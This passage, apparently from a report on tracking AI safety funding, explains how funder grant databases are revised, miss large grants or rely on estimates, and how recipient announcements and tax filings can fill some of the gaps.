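All of these databases depend on lists that funders can change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a total of $64.58 million for its 2026 main round, then lowered it to $63.13 million and publicly withdrew one of its recommendations. The 2025 total for one Coefficient fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient redated or reclassified some grants. A script that only adds new rows would keep grants that a funder has withdrawn. Replacing the whole list each time would remove those grants,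 but it would also erase the evidence that the funder had recommended them, unless someone saved the earlier copy.

A funder's list may also include fewer grants than the total it reports. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and gives them small grants, reported 1,181 "rapid grants" on November 1, but the list that visitors could browse had 851 entries. A script reading that list would miss 330 grants worth about $1.4 million.

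### Estimates or documented gifts

Manifund includes estimates because funders such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) don't publish itemized lists of their grants. AISTOF pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, and says it has raised more than $30 million and made over 150 grants since September 2023. Some of its grants are public because it made them through Manifund.

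Trace lists $47 million for AISTOF, but only 9% of that, about $4 million, is itemized grants. A database limited to those grants would make AISTOF look like a minor funder. Leaving the rest out of a total has the same effect as counting it as zero, which is certainly too low. Manifund considers guesses "more helpful than nothing" and marks them as estimates.

But readers can't check an estimate the way they can check a row that links to a grant announcement. Manifund's own figures for AISTOF in 2026 differ. Trace has $25.0 million, while the funder bulletin gives an expected $40 million and cites private communications. One figure may cover only part of the year, but an outsider can't tell from the numbers. People can also repeat an estimate without saying that it is one.

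A lump sum also doesn't identify recipients, so readers can't use it to find out who funded a particular organization. If a recipient later announces a grant from AISTOF, someone has to subtract that grant from the estimate to avoid counting it twice.

Estimates are therefore most useful for judging how much money the whole field receives, while a record of documented gifts like Naik's is better for tracing who paid whom. One database can serve both purposes if it keeps estimates and documented gifts separate, as Naik's site does with GiveWell's money-moved figures. Trace's markings should let readers exclude the estimates before adding up documented grants.

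### Grants missing from funders' own lists

In July 2026, the new AI alignment nonprofit Resolution announced a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported. This was Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, but it was still missing from Coefficient's public database on November 1.

Two other grants that Coefficient had announced in September were missing too. One gives Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. The other gives $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The three grants total at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants that Coefficient's main AI fund listed for 2026 ($240.6 million).

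That fund's list shows $324.3 million in 2025 and $240.6 million in the first ten months of 2026, so a chart based on it would have suggested that spending was slowing, when Coefficient was in fact giving far more. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organizations into the field). Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and had committed $352 million in August alone.

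Rubens had run into the same problem in November 2025. The original analysis adjusted for inflation, removed grants that appeared in more than one funder's list and scaled up incomplete data for 2025. GiveWell's list looked complete only through June, for example, so Rubens doubled the total for the first half of the year. The results seemed to show that effective altruism grantmaking had fallen steadily since 2022.

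A commenter, probably the forum user MHR, then said that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing "as much as half" of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI. Others supplied a higher GiveWell forecast and data on funders that Rubens had left out. With these additions, Rubens no longer endorsed the conclusion that overall funding was declining. But the new Open Philanthropy figures for 2024 and 2025 included unpublished grants, so they weren't comparable with those for earlier years.

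The commenter's figure was a rough upper estimate taken from another discussion, and some of the missing grants were only late. By October 2026, Coefficient's two main funds for AI and other catastrophic risks listed $409.3 million for 2025. Coefficient's stated $351 million is more than its main AI fund lists for that year, but it is hard to say how much was still missing because the other fund may include some of the fieldbuilding grants. The three missing grants from 2026 are clearer evidence of a gap because Coefficient has named them.

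Other grants may never appear, because the recipients want privacy. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers a period in which the LTFF paid out $12.16 million through 327 grants. Fifty-two grantees, whose grants were worth $1.41 million, or about 12% of the money, asked the fund not to publish reports on them. Over the LTFF's whole history, its public database shows roughly 123 fewer grants and $4.9 million less than its payout chart, and requests like these probably explain part of the difference.

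Manifund publishes all its grant information, but recommends that people seek grants unsuited to publication from other funders, such as the LTFF or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its record is complete partly because it sends private grants elsewhere, so you can't use the share of grants it publishes to estimate how much other funders keep private.

Some funders publish no list to copy. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models. By November it hadn't published a list of recipients.

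### What recipients and tax filings can recover

Recipients sometimes announce a grant months before it appears in the funder's database, and in more detail. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a guaranteed base and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. A database with a single field for the amount would have to record either $108 million, which may be too low, or $160 million, which may be too high. Resolution also plans to regrant a small part of the base, so a database that later includes those grants could count the same money twice.

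Recipients don't always disclose exactly how much a donor gave. MIRI lists an anonymous cryptocurrency investor as having given at least $500,000 in 2026. If its list runs from largest to smallest, as it seems to, the donation was between Jaan Tallinn's, at about $1.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin's, at about $5.4 million. Someone who accepts estimates could use that range, but a record of documented gifts would have to list the donation without an amount.

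A commenter on Rubens's post suggested building the totals from charities' own records, which would also include funders that nobody thinks of as part of effective altruism. The person who wrote earlier versions of the funding summary had looked into this, but found that getting data for nearly all the relevant charities was much harder than expected and that people who heard the idea were only lukewarm about it.

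Tax filings can reveal some donations that funders and recipients don't announce. Trace draws on Form 990s, the annual returns that US nonprofits file, including those of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). A grantmaker's return can show where its money went. A recipient's return is less useful for identifying donors, because the Internal Revenue Service removes their identifying details before the return becomes public, according to the *Gift and Donation Acceptance Policy* of OCCRP, a journalism nonprofit.

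The filings also arrive late. Grantable's *The Coffee Trust*, a page about a small charity unrelated to AI, warns that recent grants may not appear yet. In mid-2026, the newest grants it listed were from 2024. One charity is weak evidence, since it may have received no grants in 2025, but a similar delay would keep grants made in 2026 out of the filings until around 2028. Funders can publish their own grants much faster. FLI posted its list of eight grants from 2025, worth $7.08 million, in July 2026.
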